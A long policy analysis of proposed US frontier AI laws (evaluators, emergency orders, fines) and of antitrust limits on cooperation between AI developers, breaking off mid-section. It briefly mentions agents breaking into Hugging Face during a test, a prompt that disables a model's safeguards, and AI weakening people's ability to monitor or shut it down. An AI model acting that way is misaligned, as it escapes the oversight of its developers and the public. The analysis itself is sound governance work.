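1. The evaluator sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so officials see problems even if the developer disputes them.
2. The developer has 14 days to say what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. The evaluator has another seven days to say whether that is enough.
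4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends its response and the evaluator's opinion to the government. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. For lesser problems, the bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the evaluator's recommendations. The government must specify in its rules when "corrective action" is mandatory, but that clause may apply only to failings by the evaluators. An evaluator could be in the same position as INPO at Peach Bottom, reporting the same problem repeatedly.

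The developer would choose its evaluator, which would give the evaluator a reason to be lenient. The market has only about five customers, so losing one could ruin a small firm. The main pressure to be strict is the threat of losing its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unacceptably risky. An evaluator can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because licensed evaluators would be immune unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

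### How section 8 would stop a model

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against any frontier developer, including one too small to need an evaluator. The order could restrict training, release or internal use, and it could cover the whole model or only certain users and purposes.

1. **Notice.** The Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close, but has to explain why in writing.
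2. **Provisional order.** This needs only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days. It must describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for one. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
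4. **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding, with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.
5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the case.

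A developer has reason to request a hearing immediately, because the provisional order ends seven days after the hearing decision if the Secretary has not issued a final order by then. A request on the first day would limit the provisional order to about 37 days.

Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, the developer might never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the suspension was justified. The bill limits this power by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

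The word "imminent" is also weaker than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster could be years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't make small changes and release the model under a new name. The order probably wouldn't reach anyone else who had already downloaded the weights, unless they knew about it and were acting with the developer.

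### What the bill would have changed in June

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on another law for this unless that law expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue if officials tried to use another law anyway.

If the bill had been in force in June 2026, its effect on the export order against Anthropic would have depended on the government's reasons. If officials mainly feared a huge cyberattack, the export letter would have been unenforceable and they would have had to use section 8 instead. Anthropic would then have received a description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, rather than a 90-minute deadline and no details. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

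The company might not have got its models back any sooner. If it had asked for a hearing on 12 June, a decision would have been due by 12 July, but Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. However, he would have found it harder to hold out for promises about future models, because section 8 requires the Secretary to lift an order once its conditions are met or the risk has passed.

Officials could probably avoid section 8 by giving a different reason. If Lutnick had cited ordinary espionage or harm below the $1 billion threshold, he could still have used export law. A court would have had to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which is hard when the government keeps its evidence secret.

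### Whether the fines would deter anyone

Most violations of the reporting and evaluation duties would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, and defying an emergency order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. A company just above the top tier's revenue threshold of $5 billion over 36 months takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the smaller maximum fine is 22 per cent of its daily revenue and the larger is more than double that revenue. For a developer earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the maximum fines are 0.7 and 7.3 per cent of daily revenue.

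A fine again deters if *p* × *F*, the chance of punishment times the fine, exceeds the gain. Customers and officials would notice if a developer kept selling a suspended model, so *p* is close to 1. Suppose the model brings in a fifth of the revenue of the company with $50 billion in annual revenue, and half of that fifth is profit. Defiance would earn the company $13.7 million a day and cost it $10 million a day in fines. The fine alone would not stop it, but anyone who wilfully broke the order could also face up to ten years in prison, and the attorney general could get a court injunction.

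Hidden violations are harder to deter. If the same company concealed an incident for 100 days and had a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $10 million, less than two hours' revenue. The prison terms don't apply to late or missing reports. Either a larger fine or investigators would help, since doubling the chance of being caught, *p*, has the same effect as doubling the fine, *F*. The EU could fine this company up to $1.5 billion. The American penalty of $1 million a day would take more than four years to reach that amount.

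### No duty to help a rival

These provisions all concern cooperation with the authority. The bill does not require a developer to warn its rivals about a hazard, test models with them or delay a release until they are ready, and it contains no antitrust exemption.

The closest the FRONTIER Act comes to requiring cooperation is making each large developer explain how its safety framework incorporates widely accepted industry practices. The under secretary would send Congress and the president an anonymised summary of incidents by January 2028 and every year after that. This schedule is as slow as California's, and the bill doesn't require the under secretary to publish the summary. It also limits access to the original incident reports to staff with a specific need to know.

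Congress could fix this with a short amendment telling the under secretary to send developers anonymous warnings within days.

### The competing proposals

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | How the government could stop a model | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish plans, report incidents, admit registered evaluators | Commerce asks a federal judge | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic said it would revise it |
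| Senate duty-of-care talks | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Block a release, subject to a court challenge | No text as of mid-September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Put models through an Energy Department testing programme | No release until the model meets safety criteria | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Pause advanced development; never build superintelligence | The law itself forbids it | Introduced in September 2026 |
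| SAFE AI Act | Adopt safety frameworks, report incidents, accept outside checks | Emergency orders | Outline published in November 2026 |

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Its damage and casualty thresholds are much the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but it would not let Commerce act alone. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that it would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

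Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and on officials' ability to write rules. He added that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the events of June, Anthropic had good reason to worry about that. A judge could hear an urgent case within hours, so requiring a hearing need not cause much delay. The ban on action by other agencies is harder to defend. Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

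On 30 November Amodei published a stricter outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its proposals, including evaluators working inside companies, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Unlike incident reports, such a wait would directly slow the race between developers.

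The Senate talks involve Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. A duty of care can cover dangers that nobody has thought to list in a statute, but a developer may not know what it requires until a court rules.

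A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from releasing an advanced system until it had met safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) gives the fine as at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum for similar violations under the FRONTIER Act. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme. It would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that even nationalisation is an option.

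The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the NSA review models before release. The agency would have 30 days for each review and could take 30 more, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from slow officials, but a dangerous model could be released because the agency lacked the staff to review it in time.

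Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began in such a test and involved an unreleased model.

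Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would halt work on AI systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Because the pause would apply to everyone, no American developer would lose ground to another by being careful. However, developers could not modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, which might prevent them from fixing flaws in models that people already use. The pause could also last for years if Congress was slow to fund the department.

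Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are proposing the SAFE AI Act. Their plan resembles the FRONTIER Act but lets states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). By 19 November, they had released an outline and were still seeking comments on the bill's text.

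### Who would do the testing?

Most of these plans depend on expertise that is in short supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the evaluations and outside audits in a similar proposal from OpenAI rely on methods that don't exist yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* reaches the same conclusion about private evaluators and proposes that the government do the evaluations until a market develops. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

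The FRONTIER Act accounts for this shortage by giving the largest developers a year to hire an evaluator after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first such licence followed on 1 January 2028, developers would have until January 2029 to hire an evaluator, and the first report could arrive as late as that July. If no evaluator qualified for a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin. The yearly audits would start earlier, but they check only whether a developer follows its own framework.

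The government might not be ready to enforce the law either. The bill provides no money for the new office, and its fees may cover only the cost of the developer register. The under secretary would need no Senate confirmation and would have no fixed term, so a Commerce Secretary could appoint somebody who didn't want to enforce the law. If Congress wants evaluators to have real authority behind them, funding the office and giving the under secretary a fixed term would probably help more than raising the fines again.

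The emergency power could operate before evaluators were in place, but it would work better with them. Without technical staff, a Secretary facing an urgent warning would have to rely on the developer, a rival or an intelligence agency to say how dangerous a model was.

### One national rule, or a minimum?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act like its narrow scope. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said it focused on a handful of companies and spared start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan also wanted a single national standard, so the July text barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets (Office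 of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

Many critics objected to this. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock had called the sponsors' broader June draft the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. The Canary analysis notes that the July version's limits on states could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties meant to replace state law. It also criticises the sponsors for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections, although employees may be the only people who know about a hidden incident.

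On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. This removes the most serious objection, but also much of what the industry hoped to gain. The trade group CCIA says a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions and is mostly extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. A single standard for frontier safety alone would probably save much less, since the three state laws are already similar and apply mainly to a few very rich companies.

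### The president and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, had pushed for a committee session that month and for new language on containing models. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before the elections. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" in a post quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

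His administration has opposed even mild rules. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives their margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. That is a lot even for a popular cause, so a bill probably needs either Trump's consent or to be included in a larger bill that he doesn't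 want to veto.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that members still had no clear consensus on the main ideas, state law or whether the Senate should create a new AI committee. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University, suggested that Democrats align their bills with the framework the White House published in March. AP lists children, electricity prices and copyright among the framework's main subjects, but not catastrophic risk, so a deal might pair some of those subjects with safety rules. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, was more hopeful than a year earlier because the public was paying attention and states were passing laws.

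Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act and soon the fourth-ranking House Democrat, wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrive. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Even a law passed over Trump's veto would depend on his appointees. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue a developer that hid an incident or refused to give its evaluator access, unless the federal government was already suing over the same violation. But only the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire, could suspend a model.

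## Antitrust law and agreements between AI developers

Most of the bills in Congress would make AI developers cooperate with the government but leave cooperation between rivals to the companies. Companies that agree to hold back their models may break antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. In September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed that developers agree on limits to the rate of progress, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) on this ground.

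### Why a warning is safer than a delay

Suppose developer A finds a prompt that switches off its model's safeguards and suspects that the prompt also works on developer B's model. If A sends B the prompt, each can still decide for itself what to do, and their customers lose nothing. But if they agree that neither will release its next model until both have fixed the weakness, customers have to wait, and neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead.

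The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which applies only to agreements. A developer that delays its own model without agreeing to do so with another developer does not break section 1, however long it waits. If two developers agree to delay, a court chooses between two tests to judge the agreement.

Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. Agreements to limit output are usually treated the same way. An agreement between developers to delay new models could count as a limit on output, because customers would get fewer new models that year. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* raises this problem for rivals that agree to offer a new model only to trusted partners at first.

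Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which looks at the facts of each case in three steps:

1. The person suing must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation.
2. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, perhaps by letting them make something that none of them could make alone.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

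Developers can normally share a warning without violating antitrust law because doing so doesn't harm competition. Their obvious defense of a joint delay is that it made people safer, but the Supreme Court ruled out most of that argument in 1978.

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would push engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that companies can defend an agreement as good for competition, but can't argue that competition is bad for the public. Anyone who believes competition in an industry harms the public has to ask Congress for an exemption.

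AI developers could try to present safety as a benefit to competition, since customers may buy more from an industry they trust. That argument would probably work for joint testing, which tells customers more about what they are buying, but it is harder to make for a delay, which doesn't give them a product to buy. Experts disagree about how strict the 1978 ruling is. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one unnamed antitrust specialist thought the ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition, while another thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle any legitimate cooperation.

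A developer can also turn a lawful warning into an antitrust problem by including its business plans. If A tells B that it will hold its next model until March because of the weakness, B learns that it can also wait until March without losing ground to A. Mondaq treats sharing information about release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as legally riskier than sharing technical facts about a threat.

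Sharing sensitive information through a go-between still carries antitrust risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July appeals court ruling that revived a price-fixing claim against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The hotels allegedly never had to speak to one another because they all gave private data to the same pricing software. An evaluator that works for several AI developers would need to be careful about what it tells each of them.

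### Carmakers that held back cleaner cars

Antitrust officials have some reason to distrust joint technical work that is meant to serve the public. In the 1950s American carmakers began a joint programme to reduce smog and agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charge. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of using the programme to avoid competing to make cleaner cars.

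According to the department, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier. California law made such controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two devices. In June 1964 the state approved four, all from outside suppliers, and within weeks the carmakers said they could equip their 1966 models. They settled in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls.

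In the European case, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings from 2009 to 2014 about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution. The system could remove more nitrogen oxides than EU law required. The carmakers reached an understanding on the size of the urea tanks and how far a car should go between refills, so none of them had to fear that a rival would sell a noticeably cleaner car. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

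The carmakers' understanding that none of them would do much better than the legal minimum was illegal. But the Commission told them that they could lawfully agree on some of the other things their engineers had discussed, such as a standard filler neck for the tank.

An agreement among AI developers to delay a dangerous model would differ from the carmakers' agreement, which delayed exhaust controls that protected the public. But developers could also use common safety standards to hold back protections, for example by agreeing that none of them would give evaluators more access than the law required, or use more than a set share of computing power for safety tests. An outsider reading the agreement might find it hard to tell whether a standard was a minimum or a maximum. California got its exhaust controls because companies outside the carmakers' group showed that they were feasible, which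 is a good reason to keep any joint AI safety work open to outside scrutiny.

### What S. 5105 would allow

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or S. 5105. It would create an antitrust exemption for work on six kinds of risk. An AI system would present a covered risk if it could:

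- be stolen, copied or used by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
- substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
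- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could share information about these risks and help one another with staff, software or data. A company that received such help would need internal controls to limit the use of that help for other purposes.

Developers could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI. They would first have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill sets no waiting period and doesn't require the department to approve the plan, so a delay could begin on the day of the notice. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never find out about the agreement.

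If sued, the companies would have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Only an insubstantial part of their conduct could have another purpose. This may be hard to prove for an agreement to delay. A developer that is four months behind might agree to wait six months because it is sincerely worried about the risk, but a jury could doubt its motive after seeing one email about catching up. Because the companies carry the burden of proof, they may also have to go through an expensive exchange of documents before a judge considers the exemption.

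The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose. Even if they proved it, the attorney general could still stop an agreement that violated antitrust law by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a long American delay might let a Chinese developer with weaker safeguards take the lead. Only the attorney general could make that argument, and it could be used to end an agreement but not to win damages for customers.

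The power to stop harmful agreements matters because the bill covers limits on testing and evaluation as well as on release. A limit on testing could be sensible, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during an internal test. But developers could also use one to keep safety spending down, as in the two carmaker cases. The bill expressly rules out price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but only in its section on sharing information. For an agreed delay, the exclusive-purpose test would have to rule them out.

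S. 5105 would allow developers to cooperate but would not require them to. A developer could still conceal a hazard it discovered or ignore a warning it received. Like section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the bill could not force an unwilling company to join an agreement to wait.

### The defence bill

The sponsors also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June Republican Bob Latta filed a version with the House Rules Committee under which notices would have gone to the FTC as well as the attorney general. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that Schiff and Banks filed theirs on 13 July for possible action by the Senate. Their amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, and the separate bill introduced ten days later also protected the agreement to delay.

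Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. However, it had not become law. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the full House's bill with a Senate committee's, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. According to Lau and colleagues, members of Congress were still arguing at the start of December over what to add to the final text. Most of that argument was about computer chip exports.

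### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once had similar doubts about warning competitors of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The statement reassured companies about enforcement by the two agencies but not about private lawsuits, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption in December 2015. S. 5105 copies much of the exemption's wording.

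| | 2014 statement | 2015 law | S. 5105 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Guidance from two agencies | Statute | Bill |
| Sharing it covers | Technical information about cyber threats | Information about cyber threats, and help against them | Information and help on six kinds of AI risk |
| Agreed delays | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, after written notice |
| Effect on private lawsuits | A court may find it persuasive | Protects covered sharing | Protects companies that prove their purpose |

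The 2015 law is a good precedent for the half of S. 5105 that deals with warnings. It offers little support for the half on delays, because companies can share the details of a computer virus without agreeing with rivals on when to sell a product. Congress also originally set the 2015 law to expire after ten years, which forced it to review the exemption, whereas S. 5105 has no end date.

*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against foreign copying. It cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The summary lists sharing threat information as something companies could do, but mentions "coordinated action" only among the safeguards. Google and the advocacy group Encode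 AI support the bill.

### Do developers need an exemption?

Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Some companies may have wanted more. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

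The best evidence that antitrust law hinders cooperation between AI developers comes from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress about distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. According to Just Security, he said members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Each developer sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so the companies could probably catch more copying by working together. The forum also does not include SpaceXAI or any start-ups.

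Just Security adds that the usual ways to get assurance that an agreement is legal are slow. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a planned agreement, but the answer often takes months. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. The article, whose writers helped develop the proposal behind S. 5105, gives no example of a court or agency punishing companies for sharing a safety warning. It concedes that rivalry also discourages cooperation. A company that doesn't want to help its competitors can use its lawyers' caution as an excuse.

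Officials doubt that developers need new protection. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division in September, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, one of Woodward's predecessors, said that antitrust law already permits legitimate safety work, so it needs no exemption. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the Chamber's specialists also agreed, although many wanted guidance.

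Faster guidance would probably be enough for warnings. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about Covid projects within seven days of getting the information they needed, and they could make the same promise for AI hazards. Guidance can't help as much with an agreement to delay, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or overturn the 1978 ruling. Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. That is true of a company's own testing, but a developer may be willing to wait only if its rivals do, because it expects to lose customers by waiting alone.

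### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, objected to developers asking for safety laws and an antitrust exemption at the same time. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq, meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the developers' sincerity. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", and PYMNTS reports similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

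Companies have used safety standards to keep out competing products before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, opposed a proposal to allow plastic conduit in a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the steel companies in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

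Safety costs can keep small companies out of the market even if nobody intends it. If a safety evaluation cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $5 billion and 40 per cent of the revenue of one earning $50 million. The simplest remedy is to exempt developers below a certain size. The FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator, which would give start-ups a cost advantage over them.

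A joint delay is a poor way to keep out rivals, because any company outside the agreement can use the time to catch up. The leading developers would therefore want a law that made everybody wait. They would want this whether they were protecting their lead or feared a disaster, so Ferguson can't learn much about their motives from the request. Congress would do better to look at who would control the rules. If a public authority wrote the test, published its reasons and let any company take it, the leaders would have much less power to exclude others than if they ran the scheme themselves.

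### When the government gives the order

A legal command can avoid the antitrust problem. If an authority separately orders developers A and B to wait 60 days, neither has agreed to anything with the other, and obeying the order doesn't break section 1 of the Sherman Act. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work this way. A statute could also require every developer to give the government 90 days with a new model before release. Just Security notes that developers may fear offering more than the voluntary scheme's 30 days unless their rivals do the same, and that antitrust law discourages them from agreeing on a longer period.

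Antitrust law still applies to anything companies agree to beyond what an order requires. If the authority ordered A and B to wait 60 days and they privately agreed to wait 90, the order would not protect the extra 30.

A statute that requires joint work, such as shared testing, is more complicated because the companies have to deal with one another. American courts assume that Congress meant to leave antitrust law in force unless it clearly conflicts with the other statute. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused banks of colluding over sales of new shares. The Supreme Court blocked the claim because a regulator had the power to supervise the banks' conduct, was using it, and might set rules that conflicted with antitrust rulings. An AI law would be safer for developers if it stated which joint work was exempt from antitrust law, instead of leaving a court to decide years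 later.

State laws can also displace federal antitrust law, but only if the state clearly intends to limit competition and actively supervises the result. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to coordinate, so they don't exempt an agreement between developers to delay from federal antitrust law.

In the EU, a legal duty excuses companies from antitrust liability only if it leaves them no room to compete. The diesel carmakers could not rely on the emissions limit as a defence, because it set a minimum standard and any of them could have gone further.

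An official's informal request gives much less protection. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and later said that federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that such encouragement would have given them no immunity. Congress had created a formal way to get approval, and the companies had not used it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a formal route today.

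When officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI could comply without making any agreement with a rival. The White House accord in September was an agreement among rivals. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), its signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. President Trump can't exempt those meetings from antitrust law by calling the accord "morally binding". Standards for internal controls would probably pass the rule of reason, but an understanding about when to release models might not.

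### The subscribers' lawsuit

Even if the Justice Department approves of an agreement, customers can sue for three times their losses, and a single developer may have to pay what all the defendants owe. Suppose 20 million Americans pay $20 a month for AI services, and an illegal three-month delay makes those services 5 per cent less valuable. Their loss is $60 million, so the companies could owe $180 million plus legal fees. The largest developers could afford that, but their lawyers would still have reason to advise against the agreement.

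The four subscribers filed their case in California on 18 September and want to represent paying customers nationwide. They say the companies mostly made their deal on 12 September, when Amodei published the pacing proposal and the heads of the other three companies publicly supported it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

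The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Antitrust law has generally protected joint lobbying since the Supreme Court's *Noerr* decision in 1961. Rivals can therefore jointly ask Congress to make them all wait, although they may not be free to agree among themselves to do the same.

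The companies have a good argument that they never made a deal. Praising an essay does not commit a company to holding back a particular model, and Amodei wrote that the plan might need a waiver. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. The weeks of private talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could help the subscribers, depending on what the companies discussed.

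The subscribers also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers said that Google's search deals had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers may have the same trouble proving which models they would have had without the alleged agreement.

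Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. S. 5105 would probably not help the companies if the subscribers proved that the companies had agreed on a slowdown in September, because it protects a delay only if they notify the Justice Department first.

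## Trade secrets, speech and the courts

When the government orders a developer to share its safety work, the developer can challenge the order in court. It will probably argue that its test results are trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that it takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided how far that rule protects trade secrets a company has given to a regulator.

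### Monsanto's pesticide data

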